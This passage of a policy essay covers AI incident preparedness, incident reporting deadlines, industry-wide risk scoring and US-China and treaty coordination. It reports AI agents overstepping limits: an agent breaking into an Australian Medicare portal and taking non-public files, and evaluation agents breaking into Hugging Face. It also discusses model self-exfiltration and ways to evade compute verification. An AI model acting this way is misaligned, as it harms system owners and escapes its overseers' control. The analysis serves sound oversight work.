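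People may also dispute an agency's basic aim when it concerns the distant future. One advocate for future people might want to slow AI down to prevent extinction, another might want to speed it up so that future people inherit cures for most diseases, and no one can ask future people which they would prefer. Wiener warns that a badly chosen precaution can create another catastrophic risk, so a commissioner with a duty to oppose one danger should also have to report on the dangers of opposing it.

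Durability matters over short periods as well as long ones. If an agency's risk of ending were the same every year, Lewis's figures would imply about a 10 per cent chance of ending within ten years for agencies with budget exemption, compared with 28 per cent for those without it. The American centre's troubles with its directors took only a few months. Many people who expect rapid progress in AI think proposals for lasting institutions are irrelevant, since a body designed to last 50 years is no use if the decisive events happen in the next five. They are right about the slowest proposals. A second chamber would take decades to establish, and a government should not wait for one.

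A long-lived institution can still act quickly. The Federal Reserve's governors have 14-year terms, but in March 2020 the bank cut interest rates twice outside its scheduled meetings as the pandemic spread. It could do this because it already had the legal power, the staff and the data. A government that expects AI to advance quickly could now give an existing regulator the power to suspend a release, lend it technical staff from the testing centre, and decide the length of its board members' terms later.

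## Preparing for failures of prevention

A regulator with the power to suspend a release can still act too late, or never learn that it needed to act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The prime minister's office heard about it three months later, and OpenAI had not been required to tell the government.

### Why companies prepare too little

Mengesha argues that AI developers' safety policies assume that prevention will work. They cover tests, release conditions and limits on use, but hardly mention what developers, cloud companies and governments would do together after a failure. Even very reliable prevention eventually fails. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous events, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is

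1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The paper calls the missing ability to respond jointly a coordination gap and attributes it mainly to incentives. Everyone benefits from preparation, but the cost falls on whichever organization pays for standby staff or delays a product. Suppose a cloud company could spend $50 million a year on the ability to isolate and replace a compromised AI service. This would prevent $200 million of expected harm, but only $10 million of that harm would have fallen on the company, so it would lose $40 million by preparing.

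Nuclear operators and health agencies learned to work together over decades of accidents and epidemics. Mengesha doubts that AI developers can learn this way, because AI incidents may be more severe and leave less time to respond. They may also be hard to classify. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's network but fail to improve itself, and current policies do not specify who should respond.

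### Paying for plans

Mengesha proposes a registry of if-then plans, for which an independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Each company or agency would file the threshold at which it would act, the steps it would take and the resources it had set aside. A public authority would then compare the filings and might find, for instance, that a developer plans to switch off a compromised model while a hospital's plan depends on that model staying online. The filings could be kept confidential while the scenarios were made public.

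Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing or the right to bid for government contracts. Weak ones could bring more audits and higher capital requirements. The difficulty is that a plan costs much less to write than to carry out. If the cloud company's reward is worth $45 million a year, it comes out $5 million ahead by building the emergency capacity. But if it files the same plan and builds nothing, it keeps the whole $45 million. Building is the better choice only if

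q × (reward + fine) ≥ $40 million

where q is the chance that somebody discovers the plan is empty. With no fine, q has to be at least 89 per cent. A fine of $45 million lowers that to 44 per cent, which is still far more than reviewers could achieve by reading documents, so the registry would need inspections or surprise drills.

A company that chooses the trigger for its own bond has an incentive to pick one that will never be met. The panel could prevent this by setting a minimum trigger for each scenario.

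Mengesha acknowledges that companies may file plans they cannot carry out, that the panel may choose the wrong scenarios, and that industry or officials may capture it. The smallest useful version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency. One country could start this without waiting for others. It would be cheap, and participants would at least find out where their plans conflict.

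### Watching the whole industry

A registry makes it possible to compare plans, but not to measure whether danger is building up across the industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows a method for this from the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Macro-prudential rules deal with risks that banks share, such as large holdings of the same kind of mortgage, rather than with the soundness of each bank. AI developers also share cloud providers, training data and software tools, so a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may defeat several others'. The proposal covers systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable and less regulated than released ones.

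It has three main measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations that has an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05 scores 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score increases tenfold.

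The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. In Mehta's provisional weights, full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0 and ordinary outside access as 0.2. A thousand hours by a fully independent team would count as 1,000 or 200, depending on which level of access the developer gave the team. The third measure is a robustness score for how consistently the model follows its rules under adversarial prompts and in long tasks.

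A model with a poor profile would need stronger network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits. A sector-wide index would track how fast compute at risk was growing across the most important developers. Controls would tighten during a surge and relax in calmer periods. Mehta expects that rules which visibly relax will survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten.

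One flaw in the index is that Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems so far. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its systems in the same year, the autonomy scores would stay the same, and the index would miss the kind of shared build-up it is meant to detect. A fixed scale would avoid this. Reach is also hard to judge in advance, because an isolated model scores close to zero until it gets out. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models, but the result for an isolated model then depends heavily on where officials set that minimum.

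Developers could also choose flattering scores, as banks have done with their own risk models. Under the latest Basel rules, the international standards for banks, the figure a bank uses for its risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's own model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI, with developers disclosing both their own score and the standard one.

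### Who would act on a warning

Company staff, outside researchers and government testers would send their findings to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge the severity of each finding and pass it to the working group responsible for cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group would agree on its first steps in advance, such as isolating a network or revoking access, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same technique defeating safeguards at two developers within one reporting period.

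Mehta suggests that, in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports and the federal AI testing centre could assess them. Neither can currently require developers to report, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. The testing centre's leadership troubles make it a doubtful choice for now.

A coordinator with this much information could itself become a danger. It might spy on companies' capabilities, demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta would legally limit how officials use the reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, and give companies and civil society seats on an oversight board. Courts could review the coordinator's decisions, and its powers would lapse unless legislators renewed them. The expiry date is the hardest of these safeguards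 to judge, because it would force an abusive coordinator to defend itself but could also let a deadlocked Congress end a useful system by accident, as it did with the security programme for chemical plants.

Mehta admits that the comparison with banking has limits. AI capability has no equivalent of the accounts that inspectors check at a bank, and AI risk has no market signal comparable to investors selling a bank's shares when they think it is in trouble. Most seriously, a central bank can lend to failing banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that has spread out of control. The scores could therefore make regulators feel safer than they should. The reporting channel doesn't depend on the scores, so a government could set it up first and test the formulas later.

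### Reporting duties in other fields

Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations and the nuclear event scale as models for AI. Aviation offers two more.

| System | Who reports | Time limit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Health Regulations | Governments, to the World Health Organization (WHO) | 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify | No penalty for reporting late |
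| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | National officials, to the International Atomic Energy Agency | About 24 hours for more serious events | Voluntary, and early ratings can be wrong |
| European aviation rules | Staff to their organisation, then the organisation to the authority | 72 hours for each step | The clock starts only when somebody notices |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots and other staff, to NASA | 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | Voluntary, with no protection for crimes or accidents |

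The health regulations have two features that would suit AI. Every country must have a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. The WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak it has heard of from other sources, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. But as Mengesha notes, countries' ability to carry out the regulations still lags behind their promises.

The nuclear event scale runs from 1 to 7 and gives officials in different countries a common way to describe an event. The first rating can be wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident 4, then 5, and within about a month 7. Ratings of AI incidents would probably need similar revisions, but a scale would help regulators cope with the number of reports. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) says an official Australian review recommends that companies report when their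 systems act in ways they were not built to. If that happened in one of every million runs, a developer with two billion runs would have 2,000 incidents to report. A simple scale could separate misbehaviour that stayed inside a test, access to somebody else's system, and harm, with an urgent reporting deadline only for the last two.

American aviation shows the value of reporting near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has run a reporting system for aviation, and it removes names from the reports before sharing what it learns. AI developers could use a similar service to warn one another about failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

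California already requires large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition of such an incident focuses on physical harm and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

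### The delays of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show where time was lost. In July, agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. In June, an internal agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the Australian dates from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

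| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim finds out | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 10 September |
| Public finds out | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Later in September |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July, within three days of its end. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It could not have reported this earlier, so a duty to answer questions, modelled on the WHO's right to ask, would have been more useful in those four days than a duty to report. If a coordinator had sent details of the attack to every major developer on 16 July and required a first answer within 24 hours, OpenAI might have found the cause on 17 July. OpenAI and outside evaluators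 published detailed reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident, which would have been by 12 August.

The Australian case took much longer. From the break-in to the day the prime minister's office found out, 92 days passed:

- 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident
- 29 days before OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare
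- 9 days before the agency's warning reached the prime minister's office

The public learned of it between 92 and 103 days after the break-in, if the announcement came after the prime minister's office knew.

A 72-hour deadline like the European aviation rule would have required OpenAI to notify the agency by 15 August, 26 days sooner. California's 15-day deadline would have saved two weeks if the incident had qualified. But neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, more than half of the total. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. To shorten that stage, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor their agents in real time or check the records within a fixed time.

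The last nine days were the government's responsibility. OpenAI sent its message at 2.42 in the morning to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 35 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability", which could easily sound like a flaw that somebody might exploit one day. A contact point staffed at all hours and a severity rating in the message would probably have got the warning to senior officials in a day or two. Home affairs minister Tony Burke says AI has cut the time needed to exploit a newly found flaw to about 10 hours, less than a third of the time the message went unseen.

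IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes one earlier warning about the agency, a 2024 audit that found the agency's procedures for handling cyber incidents only partly effective.

### What the inquiries have changed

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator that could impose large fines, along with outside testing and mandatory incident reports. The review only recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which adds that the government did not release the review's findings. Officials from several of the agencies involved, including Services Australia, carried out the review, so outsiders cannot tell how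 critically it examined the government's own nine days.

Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee advised the government in October to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) covers an accusation that the government had vetted that advice before the committee sent it. The committee's final report in November made 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines.

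A company may also fear that reporting a break-in will incriminate it. Suppose it expects a $100 million fine if it reports, and a 20 per cent chance of the same fine if it keeps quiet. Its expected fine for keeping quiet is only $20 million, so it has good reason not to report. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee would address this by stopping regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI, which could discourage reporting unless it includes similar protection.

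None of this was law in early December 2026. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. Until parliament passes one, the companies decide whether to report.

Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters later that month that it was conducting a wider investigation of AI companies. Either could uncover useful facts, but neither is the work of a permanent investigative body that has no power to punish, such as the National Transportation Safety Board.

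### What a drill should test

Australia intends to handle major AI incidents under its existing crisis management framework, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. This avoids building a second system, but only practice will show whether the existing framework works. TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?* reports that in 2023, 82 per cent of Australian government agencies had a plan for cyber incidents and 69 per cent of those put it into action at least every two years, so only about 57 per cent of all agencies had a plan they regularly used.

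The Medicare case suggests a first drill that takes little effort. An organiser sends a realistic warning in the middle of the night to the address a company would actually use, and records how long it takes to reach somebody who can order a response. To test a developer, the organiser could describe suspicious activity and ask whether the company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI took about a week to answer that question in the Hugging Face case, so a company that could answer in a day would have made real progress.

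A harder drill would test whether anyone can switch off a widely used model. Mehta wants developers to write shutdown plans like the "living wills" that large banks prepare for their own failure, partly because writing one reveals who depends on the system. Hospitals and cloud companies should take part in the drill, since the developer may not know what would stop working. The drill should also include incomplete or misleading evidence, because officials in a real incident would have to decide whether to shut down a valuable service before they knew what was wrong.

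Mehta would measure how quickly the coordinator sorts a warning, how many organisations adopt the fix, how long an intruder stays in the system and how well the public account describes the event. Some drills should come without notice, since staff who know the date will make sure they are available. Passing drills is weak evidence of readiness. An agency that passes all ten of its drills could still have a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, by the same 95 per cent bound that applies to years without a catastrophe. Drills are much better for finding faults, so an agency that never fails one should make the next one harder.

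### Whether preparation weakens prevention

The objection to preparation is that people take more risks when they expect someone to limit the damage, like the people who build on a flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. Suppose an AI disaster costing $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Preparation that halves the damage saves an expected $500 million a year. If developers or regulators then take less care and the chance rises to 2 per cent, the expected loss returns to $1 billion a year.

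Preparing for ordinary disasters would have to double the chance of one before it stopped being worthwhile, which seems unlikely. Developers already ignore much of the harm that would fall on other people, so reducing that harm should not change their behaviour much. Regulators and politicians may be more likely to relax, because they can point to the emergency plan when they approve a risky model. But preparation can also improve prevention when it reveals failures. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring after the summer's incidents.

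The objection is much stronger for catastrophes that nobody could repair. If preparation would reduce the damage by only 5 per cent, an increase in the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent cancels the benefit. Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the better investment against existential risk. But the registry might reward a good plan with lighter regulation, which could directly weaken prevention. It would be safer to offer only computing time or access to government contracts, and to require developers with excellent emergency plans to pass the same tests before release as everyone else.

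## Coordinating between countries

Australia can fine OpenAI because the company does business there. It would have much less power over a foreign developer with no Australian customers whose agent broke into the same portal. Countries therefore need arrangements with one another. An international body for AI could do at least five different jobs, which require different members and powers.

### Five functions and their models

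People who propose such a body usually have an existing institution or treaty in mind.

| Function | Usual model | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Founded in 1988, first report in 1990 |
| Common standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Convention signed in 1944, organisation at work in 1947 |
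| Verification | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Proposed in 1953, founded in 1957, comprehensive inspections from the early 1970s |
| Emergency communication | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 |
| Joint limits | Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (INF) | Talks from 1981, signature in 1987 |

IPCC scientists review published studies rather than doing new research. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. A full cycle takes five to seven years. That is tolerable for climate change, where most of the evidence is public and a three-year-old study is still useful. With AI, much of the best evidence is inside companies, and developers may have replaced the models described in a draft before governments finish approving it.

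The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards for aircraft, crews and airports. A country may depart from a standard if it tells the others, but they can then refuse to let its airlines land. Similar standards for AI would be harder to write, because engineers can base aviation standards on a long accident record, whereas nobody yet knows which tests of an AI model best predict a disaster. They would also be harder to enforce, because a model can reach its users over a network, while an aircraft has to land where an inspector can look at it.

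IAEA inspectors count nuclear material and compare it with a country's records. They can do this because a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare and hard to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but a developer needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. A trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive.

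The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline quickly after the Cuban missile crisis because they did not have to agree about weapons first. A hotline for AI incidents could be harder to use. Both sides knew whose missiles were in Cuba, but an official who sees an AI agent attacking a power company may not know who is running it. A country can also refuse to answer, as China did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

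Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The United States still withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to count under a limit on what AI systems can do, and governments cannot destroy the knowledge of how to train a model.

An assessment panel and a hotline are realistic within a year or two. Inspections and limits have historically taken much longer, which is a reason to draft them early. Chatham House observes that crises seldom produce new mechanisms and more often put existing ones to use, and it recommends preparing treaties and back-channels in advance.

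### What exists in December 2026

Two bodies now assess the science. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain commissioned one of the assessments, the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. Unlike at the IPCC, no government could block a sentence. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

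The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel a mandate to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with thematic briefs as it sees fit. Its 40 members will also update governments up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* points out that the panel can't set or enforce rules.

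The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but it voted on the appointment of the panel's members the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour, including China's and Russia's, and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. The panel still published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) in July, 22 months after governments agreed to set the panel up, a start about as fast as the IPCC's.

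Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations' *Panel Members*). His dual role should help the two bodies avoid duplicating work, but it also makes them less independent of each other than they should be.

The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The recurring themes were unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights and the protection of children. Catastrophic risk was not among the main topics. The meeting's output was a summary by the co-chairs. The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027.

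Government testing institutes have also had an international network since November 2024. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia among its members. They coordinate research, build evaluation tools and try to make their safety standards compatible. The network could provide the technical staff for a future agreement, but it has no inspection powers, its American member has lost much of its leadership, and China was not a founding member.

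### The line between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials began talking about AI dangers in 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how a 2024 meeting in Switzerland went badly, with the Chinese delegation treating runaway AI as an academic worry and turning the discussion to American export controls. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

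In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange by November, according to the White House account in ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit between Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the plan for the channel before the leaders met. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement, as The Express Tribune reported in September, uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

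US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, the November talks had not yet taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

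Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the US and China each first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably on dedicated technical staff. Even then, a government can't pass on an incident until the company involved has found and reported it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's break-in in Australia, and during that time an American official would have had nothing to pass on.

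Choosing the threshold will be difficult. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the US government would not have to report an agent that got into a Chinese government portal but did no harm. Such an incident is still a useful warning, and a government that discovered the break-in itself might mistake it for espionage. A low threshold for sending a short technical message and a much higher one for urgently alerting a minister would cover both kinds of incident.

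Both sides have reasons to hold back alerts, which may reveal a weakness in the sender's systems or how far its models have advanced. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

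### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A warning line leaves countries free to build whatever they like. An agreement to stop short of some dangerous capability would restrict them more, but it runs into a problem that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied in the laboratory. In their *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups of ten played a game for money.

Each player had 20 chips to keep or put into a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each to give up, and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

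When all ten players knew that the group had to give 150 chips to avoid a loss, most groups succeeded. A player who expects the other nine to give 15 chips each can save €15 by doing the same, at a cost of €6. Making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, players still endorsed ambitious goals but gave far too little, and cooperation collapsed.

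The arithmetic explains why. Once the pool holds 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. For the person who gives it, that is worth

0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

and it costs €1. The whole group gains ten times as much, €2, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

In a second paper, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. With these payoffs, an expensive chip is worth giving if

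€15 / w + €0.05 > €1

where w is the width of the range in chips. The line is therefore at a width of about 16. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a chip returns €1.55 to its owner. If it lies between 140 and 160, the chip returns only 80 cents.

AI agreements built on capability thresholds are much closer to the wide-range case. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is possible, let alone at what level of capability. Better science would help, but it might help very little until the uncertainty falls below the dividing line, which could take a long time. If the range narrowed from 100 chips to 50, each player would still get back only 35 cents per euro contributed. By contrast, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape note in *A system under stress* that countries begin a coordinated response to a near-Earth asteroid when the probability of an impact exceeds 1 per cent. Astronomers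 can calculate that probability from the asteroid's orbit, but AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the probability of losing control.

Under the formula, the tolerable width grows with the loss, so players who stood to lose €150 instead of €15 would have reason to give even when the range was about 158 chips wide. Similarly, a government that believed an AI catastrophe would destroy its own country might hold back without being sure where the danger began. However, the government and its rivals would each have to believe this about their own country.

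Negotiators could also deter countries with a known penalty instead of relying on an unknown danger. For example, a treaty could set a maximum test score and require members to stop selling chips to any country whose developers exceed it. The limit may be too high or too low, but each government would know exactly what it would lose by crossing it. The players in the experiment faced no such penalty. They were also ten equals playing once for small sums, while AI has two leading powers that will deal with each other for decades. The collapse in the laboratory is therefore a warning about badly designed agreements, but it does not predict how countries will behave.

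### A Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

The most developed recent plan for a worldwide agreement comes from a think tank in Mumbai. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a compact that would leave national AI laws alone and deal only with the most severe risks. It covers AI-driven cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) sets out its five pillars:

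- an accord on unacceptable systems, including any that enable weapons of mass destruction or could lead to an irreversible loss of human control
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks
- an exchange for reports of incidents, near misses and test findings
- a multilateral insurance facility, whose insurers would demand strict safety standards before covering a high-risk system
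- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, which would need approval from both the developer and an independent overseer before release

Strategic Foresight Group's most original idea is demand-side governance, its term for rules set by countries that import AI. Most AI rules bind the developer, so they depend on a few countries being willing to regulate their own companies. Importing countries can also set conditions through certification, public procurement, insurance requirements or infrastructure rules. Among them, Brazil and South Africa have large markets, and the United Arab Emirates invests heavily in AI infrastructure.

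Countries that import AI can enforce safety requirements on developers much more effectively if they act together. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $200 million and each of ten countries brings it $100 million in profit. If one country demands the test, the developer will leave that market. If all ten demand the same test, the developer would lose $1 billion by leaving, so it will comply.

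However, demand-side rules have a serious limit because they apply only when somebody imports or deploys a system. A model could escape control inside its developer's own network before anybody sold it, and the two-key rule also applies only at release. To address this risk, importing countries would have to make market access depend on how a company trains its models and uses them internally, which is far more intrusive than testing a product. They would also have trouble stopping anyone from downloading an open model.

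The think tank Strategic Foresight Group bases its case on the claim that governments are already converging. As evidence, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article first published by Forbes, reports that South Korea's rules, a Chinese framework and a draft American bill all use a compute threshold of around 10²⁶ operations to identify the most powerful models. According to the peace foundation ICT4Peace, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggests a common threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the lower end of that range. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, the two ends of the range are more than three years of progress apart.

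The agreement is also mostly about which dangers matter, and much less about what companies must do. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, but the scheme is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. The GCSP article proposes a common deadline of about 72 hours for reporting incidents, as in the European aviation rules.

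Thomas Greminger (2026), director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, disputes the view that the times are too hostile for countries to coordinate on AI. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, he cites recent UN agreements on cybercrime and ocean conservation between states with very different world views. These show that agreement is possible, but countries discussed the ocean treaty for nearly two decades before adopting it.

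### A few countries or all of them

The alternative is to start with the countries that are ready. If each country independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is about 77 per cent for five countries and 0.02 per cent for the 163 that went to Geneva. In practice, governments influence one another and most treaties don't need every country to accept them, but small groups still find it easier to agree on demanding terms.

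*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* combines the two approaches. It proposes a protocol that a core group would adopt first but that would eventually apply to every country. The protocol would confine some AI development to an international joint laboratory and prohibit systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes.

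Others would let several bodies overlap, which is roughly the present situation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a series of meetings on AI in 2026, including the UN Dialogue and another with incident sharing on its agenda. When bodies overlap, a country that objects to one can still cooperate through another. The United States, for example, voted against the UN panel in February but agreed to an incident channel with China in September. However, governments can also choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements, and a small country can't send experts to every forum.

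Many Chinese institutions would prefer the UN to be at the centre of international AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) attributes weak cooperation to fragmentation and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. It was written largely by researchers and companies in China, with a co-lead from Cambridge. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The American vote on the panel suggests that a UN-centred system would have trouble getting the United States, which has the leading developers, to accept binding rules.

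Different functions can involve different groups of countries. Very few countries host companies able to train frontier models, so a handful could agree on limits to training, provided that they included both the United States and China. Incident warnings need wider participation because any country can be the victim of an incident, as Australia was.

### Checking on a rival

A limit between rivals needs verification, and the best place to start is probably the data centre. Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and manage 40 per cent of that in practice. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer needs

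10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

A data center with about 32,000 AI chips draws about 45 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. A site of that size needs a large grid connection. Few companies make such chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they find in the building.

A cheater could get around this in several ways. The same run needs only about 8,000 chips if it is spread over a year. If better methods cut the required compute to a tenth, 3,200 chips could finish it in 90 days. The work could also be split among several smaller sites. An inspector who finds the right number of chips still doesn't know whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and both sides would resist letting a rival's inspectors read the code. Chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their work might help inspectors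 tell the difference, but both governments would have to trust whoever designed the record.

Throughout the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, but they discovered the country's large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, governments agreed on a protocol that gave the IAEA wider rights to look for undeclared activity. An AI treaty should include such rights from the beginning, together with protection for employees who report a hidden project.

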